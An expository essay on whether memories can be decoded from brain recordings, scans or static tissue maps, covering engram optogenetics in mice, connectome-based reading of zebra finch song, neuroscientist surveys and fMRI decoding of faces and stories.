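### Telling a silent store from a missed signal

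A failure to decode an item is evidence that it is stored silently only if the same analysis would have found a signal of the expected size. Researchers could check this by adding an artificial signal to real recordings and weakening it until the decoder could no longer detect it. Without this check, decoding at chance may mean only that the experiment had too few trials. The discarded tilts in the 2017 data are a useful comparison because the improved analysis detected unattended tilts but not discarded ones.

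The signal may also be somewhere the instruments don't cover. Scalp electrodes combine the activity of huge numbers of neurons, and the flash studies used only electrodes at the back of the head. *Theoretical distinction between functional states in working memory and their corresponding neural states* (2020) describes an fMRI study by Christophel and colleagues that decoded unattended items from two areas, one in the parietal lobe and one in the frontal lobe. Attended items could also be decoded from visual cortex. The paper argues that the brain may represent the same item differently depending on whether the person is using it. If so, a decoder trained on attended items would have learned the wrong patterns for unattended ones.

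Recording single neurons gives finer resolution but samples only some of the neurons that could hold an item. In *History bias and its perturbation of the stimulus representation in the macaque prefrontal cortex* (2026), information about the previous trial's stimulus disappeared from the recorded neurons when a new stimulus appeared, then returned later. The study notes that other brain areas may have held it in the meantime. *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations between concepts* (2021) makes a similar point about human neurons that fell silent and then became active again.

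Briefly stopping the relevant neurons from firing would give better evidence for a silent store. If the memory survived, continuous firing could not have been the only thing holding it. Even a silent store might be readable without a probe, because primed synapses differ physically from rested ones. Someone who could measure the synapses and knew which neurons they connected might decode the item, much as an observer of the toy gene network could read m. Wolff and colleagues expect future work to benefit from direct measurements of synaptic strength, membrane voltage and transmitter levels.

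## Long-term memories in brain tissue

Calcium in a synapse clears within seconds, but people remember childhood addresses for decades. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool a patient and stop the blood flow, which stops the brain's electrical activity. *Structural brain preservation* reports that this has no major effect on long-term memory. Some lasting physical change must therefore hold these memories. The worm *C. elegans* may also keep a learned behaviour through freezing and revival, but *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, one of whose authors ran that experiment, notes that nobody has independently replicated it.

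An observer might be able to read a brain's long-term memories from a record of the still tissue, without watching the brain at work, if the record showed the right features and the observer knew how to decode them. It is not obvious which features those are. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) gives the example of dendritic spines, the tiny bumps on neurons where many synapses sit. On mature neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, spines disappear when the tissue is cooled and return to the same places when it is warmed. A picture of the cold tissue would show no spines, but something in the tissue must still mark where they belong.

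### Waking a memory with light

Neuroscientists can make a mouse recall a particular fear by stimulating the neurons that were active when the mouse learned it. *How Does the Sparse Memory “Engram” Neurons Encode the Memory* describes the method, which uses c-fos, a gene that neurons switch on after strong activity. In specially bred mice, neurons that switch on c-fos also produce a protein called tTA, which turns on an added gene for channelrhodopsin-2. Channelrhodopsin-2 makes a neuron fire when blue light reaches it. The drug doxycycline blocks tTA, so experimenters keep the mice on the drug and withdraw it only for the training. Neurons active during that period become sensitive to light.

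The training is usually contextual fear conditioning, in which a mouse receives foot shocks in a distinctive box and later freezes when returned to it. Shining blue light on the tagged cells in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, can make the mouse freeze in a different box where it has never been shocked.

Ryan and colleagues (2015), in *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia*, used this method on memories that mice seemed to have lost. They injected the mice immediately after conditioning with anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making proteins. According to *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning*, the moderate dose prevented the usual strengthening of synapses but still let active neurons make channelrhodopsin. The mice later showed amnesia for the box, but light on the tagged cells still made the mice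 freeze.

*A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus* defines a silent engram as one that artificial stimulation can activate but natural cues cannot. Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia*, found that light could still evoke a memory stored this way at least eight days after training, although weak light worked less well. According to *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026), the cells of a silent engram keep their pattern of connections but lack the synaptic strength for natural recall, and strengthening their synapses can make the memory accessible again. If so, an outsider with a good enough map of the connections might find a memory that its owner can't retrieve.

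Ordinary forgetting can leave silent engrams too. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (2023) describes mice that learned to fear a box when they were 17 days old. Mice normally forget what they learn at that age. At 63 days old, the trained mice spent 12 minutes in a different box, with the light on or off in three-minute periods, and froze more when it was on. The light did not cause freezing in a comparison group that had the same number of tagged cells but had received no shocks, so the light alone doesn't explain the freezing.

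The claim that a memory survives without new proteins is less secure. *Comprehensive protein synthesis inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall* (2026) found that combining anisomycin with a second inhibitor, cycloheximide, impaired both natural and artificial recall. The same team had previously abolished artificial recall by blocking protein synthesis for six hours. The dose in the 2015 experiments may have let the cells make enough protein to store something. But a complete block would also stop cells from making channelrhodopsin, so researchers who use a stronger block have to show that the tagged cells still respond to light.

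The commentary *Rehebbilitating Memory* accepts that the memory survives but disputes why the mouse can't recall it. In several experiments, giving the inhibitor again shortly before the test reversed the amnesia. The commentary suggests that the animal stores the memory together with the internal state the drug produced, and recalls it more easily when that state returns. Natural recall would then depend on the animal's internal state rather than on the synaptic changes the drug prevented.

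Whichever explanation is right, these experiments probe the brain, and the experimenters already know what the mouse has learned. They chose the box, gave the shocks and opened the tagging period at the right time. If a colleague trained four mice in four different boxes and did not say which mouse had been in which box, light would make all four freeze, but the freezing would not show which box each had been in. Memories formed before the tagging would have no light-sensitive cells.

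Probing a memory can also add content to it. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) reviews experiments in which activating an engram while presenting a new stimulus created a false memory linking the two.

### Reading a song from a bird's brain

*Reading the Book of Memory* (Seung, 2009) proposed a way to read a memory without activating it. Its example was the song of the zebra finch, which a young male learns by imitating an adult. The song repeats a motif that usually lasts between half a second and a second. A brain area called HVC controls the song's timing through neurons that project to another area, RA, which drives the neurons that control the vocal muscles. Some of these HVC neurons stay silent during the motif, and each of the others fires one burst per motif, at a moment that varies by less than a millisecond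 between performances.

One theory is that the neurons form a chain in which each group sets off the next. If so, the order in which they fire should be clear from their connections, though not from their positions in HVC, because neurons that fire one after another may be far apart.

To recover the order, an anatomist would first have to image HVC with an electron microscope, trace its neurons and list which of the RA-projecting neurons connect to which. Let Cᵢⱼ be 1 if neuron j connects to neuron i and 0 if it doesn't. A computer then looks for a firing time tᵢ for each neuron that makes

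Q = ½ Σ Cᵢⱼ(tᵢ − tⱼ − 1)²

as small as possible, where the sum runs over all pairs. Q is small if most connections lead from one neuron to another that fires about one step later.

For example, take three neurons with connections from Y to X and from X to Z. Q is zero if Y fires at time 0, X at time 1 and Z at time 2, so the order is Y, X, Z. If there were also a stray connection from Z back to Y, the three connections would form a loop. Q would then be smallest when all three neurons had the same time, so the order would be lost.

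The method can tolerate some stray connections in longer chains because the chain's own connections outnumber them. Seung simulated 50 neurons, each connected to the next five in the chain, and added each remaining possible connection with a probability of 1%, which gave 235 chain connections and about 22 strays. After he shuffled the neurons, the method recovered an order that was imperfect but good enough to show the chain. It found no such order in a random network with the same number of connections. It also failed on chains with more strays, and Seung expected that real brains would need better algorithms.

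This would be a static reading even in the strict sense, because sorting connections doesn't require simulating the neurons' firing. However, electron microscopy destroys the tissue. In one method, the machine repeatedly shaves a thin layer off a block of brain and photographs the newly exposed face.

Seung identifies two ways the reading could go wrong. First, a chain of strong connections might be hidden among many weak backward ones, and a list of connections without their strengths would not reveal it. Larger synapses tend to be stronger, so the strengths could be estimated from the same images. Second, the rule for reading the connections could be overfitted. If every neuron has its own label and the rule for connecting labels can be as complicated as necessary, the rule can list the whole connectome (the complete map of connections). The same problem arises with a one-time pad when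 the key supplies the message. Seung proposes fitting the rule to some pairs of neurons and testing whether it predicts the connections between others.

To work out how the song sounded, an observer with the correct firing order would still have to trace the connections from HVC through RA to the vocal muscles and know what each muscle does. But the firing order would itself be a prediction about a learned behaviour, and researchers could check it against recordings made before the bird died.

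Seung thought that a similar method might recover spatial memories from the CA3 region of a rat's hippocampus. Some neurons there fire only when the rat is in a particular place. If neurons that fire in neighbouring places have stronger connections, a computer could arrange the neurons on a flat map so that strongly connected ones are close together. If the rat had known only one environment, the map might show how the places in it were arranged. It would not show which way round the map goes or what the rat found at any point on it. If the rat had known several environments, each neuron would need a position on several maps, and Seung left separating the maps to future research.

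### How far the song project has got

In *EM connectomics reveals axonal target variation in a sequence-generating network*, Kornfeld, Benezra and colleagues (2017) tested whether HVC has the kind of connections a chain needs. Earlier recordings had cast doubt on this, because only 0.7% of nearby pairs of RA-projecting neurons seemed to be connected. The team labelled some of these neurons, imaged a block of HVC and identified the cells that received their synapses.

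Close to the cell body, 115 of 121 synapses led to inhibitory neurons and only 4 to other RA-projecting neurons. On six axon fragments that probably lay further from their cell bodies, 150 of 407 synapses led to RA-projecting neurons. So the earlier recordings had sampled neurons too close together to show most of the connections. Kornfeld and colleagues estimate that each RA-projecting neuron receives roughly 200 synapses from others, which might be enough for a chain.

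They did not test whether the neurons connect in the order in which they fire. Their block had a volume of about 2 million cubic micrometres, and they estimate that a complete reconstruction of the timing circuit could require as many as 500 million, about 250 times as much. Collecting the images alone might take most of a year. Seung's method needs a substantial share of the connections, because otherwise stray connections would obscure the chain.

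More recent evidence suggests that HVC is a reasonable place to look. Trusel, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, find that HVC can produce the full sequence of learned syllables without its main inputs, and that exciting HVC neurons during a song makes the bird restart the song. But the web page of Kornfeld's research group, *Connectomics of learned behaviour* (MRC LMB), still describes linking an individual bird's song to its connectome as a long-term goal.

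*Connectome analysis methods for a neural circuit central to imitation learning*, a 2026 poster, proposes mapping Avalanche, a brain area that may evaluate a young bird's singing, at two stages of learning. Because imaging destroys the tissue, the two maps would have to come from different birds, and the researchers would need to separate the effects of learning from ordinary differences between individuals.

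### A prize for the first decoded memory

Aspirational Neuroscience, a group run by the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, offers $100,000 for decoding a non-trivial memory from a static map of synaptic connections. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, calls this an eventual grand prize for the first true demonstration. Smaller awards of $25,000 go to four outstanding papers at a time. The 2025 awards were due that November at the annual meeting of the Society for Neuroscience. The Transmitter's *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?* reports that a panel at the meeting discussed whether such decoding is possible.

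The Brain Preservation Foundation (2019) designed the prize to make people aware that laboratory methods might already preserve the information in a human brain until future technology can read it. Awarding a prize to papers that bring this closer doesn't show that it will work.

*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) reports that neurons with similar responses to visual scenes are more likely to connect. Seung's approach needs this kind of rule. But the rule describes a tendency across many neurons, and what a neuron in visual cortex responds to is not a memory of a particular event.

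A convincing demonstration would have to keep the answer from the decoders. One team could train each mouse to take either the left or the right route through a maze, then give a second team only images of the brains. One correct answer would be weak evidence because guessing succeeds half the time, but guessing would get ten out of ten right only about once in a thousand attempts. The decoders would still only be choosing between two routes they already knew about. Discovering from the images alone that a mouse had learned a maze would be much harder.

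### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Anatomists published a connectome of *C. elegans* in 1986, after more than a decade of work. The worm has about 300 neurons and 7,000 synapses. Each neuron has a name, since the same neurons occur in almost the same arrangement from worm to worm. Researchers have used the connectome to work out which neurons might make the worm swim away from a touch, then tested these ideas by destroying individual neurons with a laser.

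The connectome poorly predicts how signals travel between many of these neurons. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light while recording calcium, a sign of activity, in the others. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons. The responses differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring, and the map of responses predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than those models did.

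Experiments with mutant worms traced part of the difference to neuropeptides, molecules that neurons release outside synapses. They can carry a signal between neurons that have no direct connection, so the signal's route does not appear in a wiring diagram. A diagram may also not show whether a connection excites or inhibits its target. If this were unknown for only 20 connections, the diagram would fit more than a million different circuits.

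This is evidence against reading a worm's behaviour from its wiring alone, but not against static reading in general. Neuropeptides and their receptors are physical parts of the worm, and a record that included them might explain many of the responses.

The atlas combines recordings from many worms, and the standard connectome shows mainly what worms have in common, so neither map records what one worm has learned. To decode an individual worm's memory, an observer would have to find how that worm differs from others and know which differences came from learning.

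### Filling the gaps with a task

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues had more success with wiring by also assuming what it is for. They simulated a network with the measured connections among 64 cell types in the part of a fruit fly's visual system that detects motion. The connectome did not show how each type of neuron responds or how strong its synapses are, so the team adjusted these unknowns by computer until the network could detect motion in moving images.

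The simulation's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, even though it was not fitted to recordings of the fly's neurons. As a key, the assumption that the circuit detects motion supplied some of the content, but it had to be combined with the wiring to show which cells respond to which kind of motion.

Choosing a task would be much harder for an individual memory. Biologists know that flies see motion, and every healthy fly has much the same circuit for it. With a memory, the observer is trying to find out what the animal learned. If an observer assumed that a bird's circuit produced a certain song, and adjusted the simulation until it produced that song, the song would have come from the assumption. The observer would have to assume something more general, for instance that the circuit produces some fixed sequence of sounds, and the wiring would then have to determine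 which sequence.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues mention another simulation, a model of the whole fruit fly brain reconstructed from images of preserved slices. It partly reproduced the fly's feeding behaviour, which is instinctive and so doesn't depend on an individual fly's history. Both fly studies also involve running a copy. If a simulation reproduced something an individual had learned, it would show that the record contained the memory.

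### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Thirty-three specialized in engrams or related research, and the other 279 had contributed to recent meetings of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

Among respondents, 45.6% agreed and 32.1% disagreed that, with enough scientific knowledge, it would be possible in theory to read at least one specific, non-trivial memory from a static snapshot of an animal's whole brain. The memory could be a route through a maze or a password, for example, and the snapshot could show individual molecules. A larger share, 70.5%, agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of changes in connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular or subcellular details. Some respondents therefore seem to believe that memories are in the connections but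 doubt that anyone could read them from a snapshot.

Their answers about what else a reader would need may explain why. The most common choice was measurements of changing brain activity (46.5%), followed by information about the animal's experiences and mental states (43.0%). The second is part of a key for decoding the snapshot, so someone who chose it might think that the snapshot contains everything the animal remembers, but that an outsider could not interpret it without knowing something about the animal's life.

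The survey also asked people for probabilities on the assumption that aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes brain tissue with chemicals before storing it in the cold, had worked perfectly. The procedure preserves the shapes of cells and probably the positions of most of their molecules, but stops all activity and removes the electrical and chemical gradients across cell membranes.

| Question about the preserved brain | Median probability |
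|---|---|
| Does it contain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories? | 41% |
| Could it yield a working emulation, given recordings only from other animals of the species? | 40% |
| Could it yield a working emulation, given recordings from the same animal? | 62% |

An emulation here means a digital copy whose behaviour, including what it remembers, is indistinguishable from the original's. The median answers for the date of the first emulation were about 2045 for *C. elegans*, about 2065 for a mouse and about 2125 for a human.

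The 41% median makes opinion look more moderate than it was. Answers clustered around 10% and 75%, with relatively few in between. The first two medians are also oddly close, because an emulation would need far more information than decoding a few memories would. Many respondents may have treated both as the same question about whether structure is enough.

The engram specialists gave a median of 30% for decoding, compared with 50% for the COSYNE group. There were so few specialists that this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10), but the survey is also too small to rule out an effect of expertise.

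Of those who received an invitation, only 12.1% of the specialists and 7.3% of the COSYNE group responded, and about a quarter of those did not finish. The invitation mentioned the neuroscience of memory but not brain preservation, which should have reduced the number of people who took part because of strong views on preservation. The survey didn't distinguish between memories of events and learned skills such as a bird's song, although one might be easier to read than the other. One author works at the European Biostasis Foundation and another co-hosts the memory-decoding journal club, so it would be useful for researchers with no stake in preservation to repeat the survey.

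Respondents also disagreed about how detailed a snapshot would have to be. Most thought that a reader would need to see structures about 500 nanometres across and could ignore the arrangement of atoms within molecules. They did not clearly agree about the scales in between. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues contrast this with genetics, where three letters of DNA specify one building block of a protein. Neuroscientists have not agreed on an equivalent unit for memory.

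## Human recall compared with brain scanning

Most people can give a childhood address within a second or two, without knowing anything about synapses. A neuroscientist with a complete image of a person's brain tissue could not yet find the address in it. Scanning a living brain falls between these cases, because the scanner records blood flow or voltage while the person remembers, and a trained decoder uses the recording to estimate what the person has in mind.

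### Completing a pattern

Recall usually starts from a cue, as when a face brings back a name. A common explanation is pattern completion. Neurons that fire together during an event strengthen their connections, so a cue that later activates some of them also activates the rest. John Hopfield described a simple network of this kind in 1982. The version below has eight units, each set to plus or minus, and stores patterns for two people.

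| Person | Face (units 1–4) | Name (units 5–8) |
|---|---|---|
| A | + + + + | − − − − |
| B | + + − − | + + − − |

Every connection starts at 0. For each person, the connection between two units goes up by 1 if their signs match and down by 1 if they differ. Units 3 and 5 differ for both people, so their connection ends at −2. Units 1 and 5 differ for A and match for B, so theirs ends at 0.

To recall a name, we set the four face units, and each name unit adds up their signs, each multiplied by the connection between the two units. A's face gives unit 5 a total of 0 + 0 − 2 − 2 = −4, so it turns minus. The other three name units calculate their signs the same way, which completes A's name. B's face produces + + − −. Both memories are spread across the same connections, and the face we set determines which name is recalled.

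The network can also produce a name for a face it hasn't learned. The face − − − −, for example, produces the name + + + + with totals of 4, as large as the totals for a real name. The size of the totals therefore doesn't show whether the name is real.

Many neuroscientists think that CA3, the hippocampal region where Seung hoped to find a rat's spatial maps, completes patterns in a similar way, because its neurons connect extensively with one another. Human recall also involves searching for good cues and rejecting answers that seem wrong.

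### Memories as messages

*Self-Improvising Memory* (Levin, 2024) gives the person remembering a more active role. Levin divides a life into a series of momentary selves, each lasting perhaps a few hundred milliseconds. In his account, an engram is a note from an earlier self that the present self must interpret in new circumstances. On this view, memory preserves what matters about an experience but not the details.

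Levin's main example is the caterpillar, which takes apart much of its brain on the way to becoming a butterfly or moth, yet keeps some memories. He argues that a butterfly has no use for instructions about crawling to a leaf, so the insect must carry over a general lesson and fit it to its new body. Experiments have shown that some memories survive, but the refitting is largely his inference. In the best-known experiment, by Blackiston, Casey and Weiss (2008), caterpillars learned to avoid an odour that came with electric shocks, and many still avoided it as moths, though avoiding a bad smell is much the same response for both.

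Levin also cites monensin, a drug that triggers tail regrowth in tadpoles but leg regrowth in froglets. This is good evidence that one signal can have different effects in different receivers, though it concerns regrowth and not the recall of an event. Experiments in which extracts from trained sea slugs changed the behaviour of untrained ones are more relevant to memory. But the training had only strengthened a defensive reflex, so the extract may have carried very little information.

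He also argues that learning compresses experience into data that look random and come with no instructions, so the later self must interpret them creatively. This conclusion doesn't follow, because a compressed computer file also looks random, yet the right program expands it the same way every time.

Other parts of the article are openly speculative. Levin's working hypothesis is that memory has no single physical substrate and that cells may use almost anything around them as a scratchpad. He also suggests that memories might be agents that help shape the minds that use them. The evidence about caterpillars and sea slugs would be the same if memories were entirely passive.

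The more modest claim, that the brain reading a memory contributes to what the memory means, does matter for decoding. The same engram could lead to different recollections at age 20 and at age 60, so an outsider may need a record of the owner's present brain as well as the engram. But needing this larger record does not mean that the outsider has to probe the brain.

### How recall changes a memory

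Recalling a name from the eight-unit network leaves its connections unchanged, but Levin notes that recall in the brain does more than read what is stored. The best-known evidence is *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval* (Nader, Schafe and LeDoux, 2000). Neuroscientists had generally thought that a new memory needs new proteins for some hours and is then stable. Nader and colleagues taught rats that a tone predicted a shock. A day later they played the tone once, without a shock, then injected anisomycin, which blocks protein synthesis, into the amygdala, a region involved in fear.

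When the rats heard the tone again the next day, they froze much less than rats that had received a harmless injection. The drug did not reduce freezing if the experimenters left out the reminder or waited six hours after it to inject the drug. Nader and colleagues concluded that retrieving a memory makes it unstable for a while and that the brain has to store it again, a process called reconsolidation. As with the drugged mice in engram experiments, the rats might still have had the memory but been unable to retrieve it.

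Many laboratories have reported similar effects, but the effect depends on the reminder and the memory. Suzuki and colleagues (2004) found in mice that a very short reminder did not make a memory vulnerable, and that older or stronger memories needed longer reminders. Some attempts to reproduce the effect have failed. Luyten and colleagues (2021) tested four drugs, including anisomycin, in a series of experiments on rats that had learned to fear a tone, and found no amnesia. Unlike in the 2000 experiment, they injected the drugs into the body instead of the amygdala, but other researchers had reported amnesia with similar methods.

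The evidence in people is weaker. Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks (2016) tried four times, without success, to repeat a well-known result in which memory of a finger-tapping sequence was damaged when people practised it and then learned another one. In three further experiments with sequences resembling phone numbers, retrieval seemed to protect the old memory.

That protection fits a more dependable finding, the testing effect. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had one group of students study a prose passage in four sessions. A second group studied it once and then took three tests, writing down whatever they could remember without being told what they had missed. Five minutes later, the first group recalled 83% of the passage and the second group 71%. A week later, the first group recalled 40% and the second group 61%.

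Recall can therefore weaken or strengthen what it retrieves, but this differs from quantum measurement, to which Bohr compared introspection. The limit on measuring an unknown photon applies to every possible instrument, and it links the disturbance to how much the observer learns. In the rats, the damage depended on a drug and its timing, and the experimenters learned no more from the rats whose memories they damaged than from the others. No law of physics prevents someone from reading a synapse without making the animal remember.

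Most of today's scanning methods don't avoid the problem, though, because they make people remember. Murphy and Rissman (2020), in *Evidence of memory from brain data*, point out that testing for a memory could modify or strengthen it, and that questioning can raise a person's confidence. A second scan of the same witness might then pick up changes caused by the first.

### Recognising a face in the scanner

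Rissman, Greely and Wagner (2010), in *Detecting individual memories through the neural decoding of memory states*, tested whether fMRI could show that someone had seen a particular face before. Sixteen people studied 200 faces. About an hour later, in the scanner, they saw those faces mixed with 200 new ones and pressed a button for each to show whether they remembered it and how confident they were. They were right about 71% of the time, which left many mistakes to analyse.

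The mistakes made it possible to separate the feeling of recognition from actual past exposure. The table gives the decoder's score for each comparison. The score is the chance that the decoder correctly ranks two faces picked at random, one from each group. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Faces the decoder had to tell apart | What differed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Old faces called old, new faces called new | Feeling and exposure | 0.83 |
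| Old faces called old, old faces called new | Feeling only | 0.75 |
| New faces called old, new faces called new | Feeling only | 0.70 |
| Old and new faces, all called old with low confidence | Exposure only | 0.59 |
| Old and new faces, all called new with low confidence | Exposure only | 0.51 |

The decoder was much better at detecting whether a face felt familiar than whether the person had seen it. When people wrongly rejected an old face, their scans gave the decoder no usable sign that they had seen it an hour earlier. The last two rows cover only low-confidence answers, because people made too few confident mistakes to analyse. (Murphy and Rissman give the 0.83 as 83% accuracy. The accuracy was 76% when the decoder had to guess on every face, and up to 95% when it answered only where it was most certain.)

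In a second experiment, seven people judged whether each face was male or female, so they had no reason to think about whether they had seen it before. The score for distinguishing old faces from new ones was 0.56, compared with 0.71 when the same people were trying to remember. So the scans revealed past exposure mainly when people were trying to recall it.

Real experiences can be easier to decode than faces on a screen. In 2016, Rissman, Chow and colleagues had people wear a camera round their necks for three weeks. In the scanner a week later, they saw short sequences of photographs from their own lives and from other people's. Murphy and Rissman report that the decoder identified whether an event came from the participant's own life or someone else's 91% of the time on average. But the participants themselves made too few errors for the team to test whether the decoder could tell true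 memories from false ones.

The result was far weaker when people did not have to judge anything. Erez, Gagnon and Owen (2021), in *Differentiating Real-World Autobiographical Experiences without Recourse to Behaviour*, pushed 12 people, each wearing a camera, round a shopping mall in a wheelchair. A week later the volunteers watched video clips in a scanner. A decoder trained on the other participants' scans distinguished a person's own clips from someone else's clips of the same shops 56% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Training on the same person's scans raised this to 61%. The comparison isn't exact, because the clips looked more alike than photographs from different lives would, but it suggests that part of the 91% came from judging.

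In a brain scan, knowing about an event also looks much like having taken part in it. Murphy and Rissman describe a 2015 experiment in which some people carried out a mock theft, some only planned it and some read about details of it. Researchers could use fMRI to tell who knew the details, but not to reliably tell which group each person was in. Decoding can also fail when people don't cooperate. In another experiment, the decoder's accuracy fell to chance when people hid their knowledge by treating familiar faces as new and thinking of someone they knew whenever they saw a new face.

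In 2008 an Indian court convicted Aditi Sharma of murdering her fiancé, relying partly on an EEG test in which she sat silently and listened to statements about the crime. Two years later, Rissman and colleagues knew of no peer-reviewed experiments describing the method. Rissman and Murphy (2024) still describe decoding single memories as promising rather than ready for use.

### Decoding a story

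In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023) tried to recover whole stories, whereas recognising a face requires only a yes or a no. According to Science News' *Neuroscientists decoded people’s thoughts using brain scans* (2023), three people each spent at least 16 hours in an fMRI scanner, mostly listening to a storytelling podcast. The team used the scans to fit a model that predicts a person's brain activity from the words they hear.

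To decode a new story, a language model generates several possible continuations of the text. The fitted model predicts the brain activity each one would cause, and the program keeps the continuations whose predicted activity best matches the scan. This process repeats throughout the story. When one person heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the output was "She has not even started to learn to drive yet". Measured word by word, between 92% and 94% of the output was wrong, but a good paraphrase would also score badly on that measure.

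The method recovered the rough content of silent films that people watched and of rehearsed stories that they told themselves without speaking. The rehearsed stories are the closest it came to reading memory, because nothing in the scanner supplied the words. However, people were recalling the stories on instruction during the scan.

A language model can write fluent sentences without brain data, so part of the decoded text comes from the model rather than the scans. Tang and colleagues therefore compared the decoded text with text the same model produced without the scans. The decoded text was closer to the real stories, which is evidence that the scans contributed something.

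People could also stop the decoder from recovering a story by naming animals, doing arithmetic or telling themselves a different story while they listened. A decoder fitted to one person did not work on another, and Doctrow's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* adds that fitting one would need the person's active cooperation.

That protection has since weakened. In *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, Tang and Huth (2024) trained decoders on some people and transferred them to others by matching their brain responses. In the journal version, *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, Huth and Tang (2025) could do the matching with silent films, so the new person did not have to listen to stories first but did have to lie still in a scanner and watch.

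*Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) used 13.5 hours of scans from each of eight people, and found that adding hours for one person improved decoding more than adding people. Its decoders captured grammar better than meaning, which seems at odds with the idea that scans mainly reveal gist, although its method differs from that of Tang and colleagues. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d’Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) decoded single words from EEG or magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, instead of fMRI. Across nine datasets, with a total of 723 participants and five million words, their system could decode some words absent from its training data. Magnetoencephalography gave better results than EEG, and reading was easier to decode than listening.

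All of this concerns words that people were taking in at the time. Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, came closer to memory by generating written descriptions of short videos from fMRI scans, both while people watched the videos and when they later recalled them. *Brain-CLIPLM* (July 2026) takes a more cautious approach to EEG, recovering a few key words and having a language model build the sentence around them. This may suit a noisy signal, but only the key words can count as decoded, since the model supplies the rest.

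### What the cue and the training contribute

A person can recall a holiday that nobody else has catalogued, but a decoder can usually identify a memory only if someone has already catalogued it. For example, the paper *Two years later* reports that a decoder could use fMRI scans to identify which of three two-week-old personal memories someone was recalling, with accuracy above the one in three expected by chance. The researchers had fitted the decoder to other scans of the same person recalling the same three memories, so it would have chosen one of them even if the person had been recalling a fourth.

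In face experiments, the photograph is the cue and therefore a probe. The observer already has the face and learns only how the brain responds to it. Murphy and Rissman wrote in 2020 that no scanning method could reconstruct a memory without a cue, and that in every experiment up to then the researchers had known the truth in advance. A detective often doesn't know what the culprit saw, so a suspect whose brain shows no recognition of a sofa from the crime scene might still have been there, but in the dark.

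Some decoding works without a cue for each item. *Multivariate cross-classification* describes an experiment in which Polyn and colleagues trained a decoder on brain activity recorded while people studied famous faces, places and objects. Later, when people recalled the items in any order, activity resembling the right category returned several seconds before they spoke. Once the decoder was trained, this was passive observation, but it revealed only the category, and only for items people were about to name.

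*Can we read minds by imaging brains?* (Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs, 2022) proposes a rule for which experiments count as mind reading. Researchers may use anything to fit the decoder, including what people say. During the test, the decoder may use only brain data, and the person must not be deliberately sending a message. If a paralysed patient agreed to count backwards for "yes" and picture a calm lake for "no", a scanner could pick up the answer, but the patient would be communicating, as they would by blinking, so the experiment would not count.

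This is a reasonable test of mind reading, but it is too lenient a test of whether an observer can avoid interacting with the system, because it ignores how the decoder was trained. Sixteen hours of chosen stories count as probing, even if the final scan involves none. Transferring a decoder from other people reduces the probing each person has to undergo, and might one day remove the need for it if brains were similar enough.

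### Information the brain uses

Decoding something from a scan does not show that the brain uses it. de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, distinguish between two possible receivers of a signal, the experimenter and the rest of the brain. Neurons might fire whenever a certain object appears, and an experimenter could then decode the object from how fast they fire. But if other neurons respond only to the timing of the spikes, the firing rate is a by-product that the brain does not use. The difference between what the experimenter measures and what neurons receive is greater for fMRI. A typical three-millimetre cube of visual cortex contains about 40,000 neurons, and no neuron receives the cube's average blood-oxygen level as an input.

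In *Decoding the Brain* (2019), Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the assumption that being able to decode information from a pattern of activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. A decoder can exploit any statistical difference, including ones that have no effect on behaviour.

Suppose the doorbell latch that controls a hall lamp has a resistor in its circuit that warms up whenever the latch is high. An engineer with a thermometer could tell that somebody had rung the bell, although the lamp responds only to voltage. Cooling the resistor would leave the lamp on, but forcing the latch low would turn it off. The heat is good evidence that somebody rang the bell, but it isn't the stored content, because it doesn't affect what the system does.

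The objection therefore weakens claims about where a memory is more than claims that an outsider can find out what it contains. A detective could infer the content from a by-product, like the resistor's heat. But that inference could be wrong if something else affected the by-product, as a heater placed next to the resistor would.

Researchers can test whether a signal affects behavior by changing it. Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) trained monkeys to report which way a field of dots was moving. They passed a small current through a cluster of neurons that responded to one direction, and the monkeys became more likely to report that direction. Robinson and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on memory. They used light to activate hippocampal neurons that normally fired where a mouse received a reward in a virtual corridor, and the mouse began licking for the reward elsewhere. Using light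 to make tagged mice freeze is the same type of test.

Artificial stimulation may produce activity that never occurs naturally, so researchers also need to silence the neurons and see whether recall suffers. They can't do either in healthy people at the resolution of an fMRI decoder. Magnetic pulses altered people's memory judgements in the working-memory experiments, but each pulse affects far too many neurons to target only the pattern a decoder uses.

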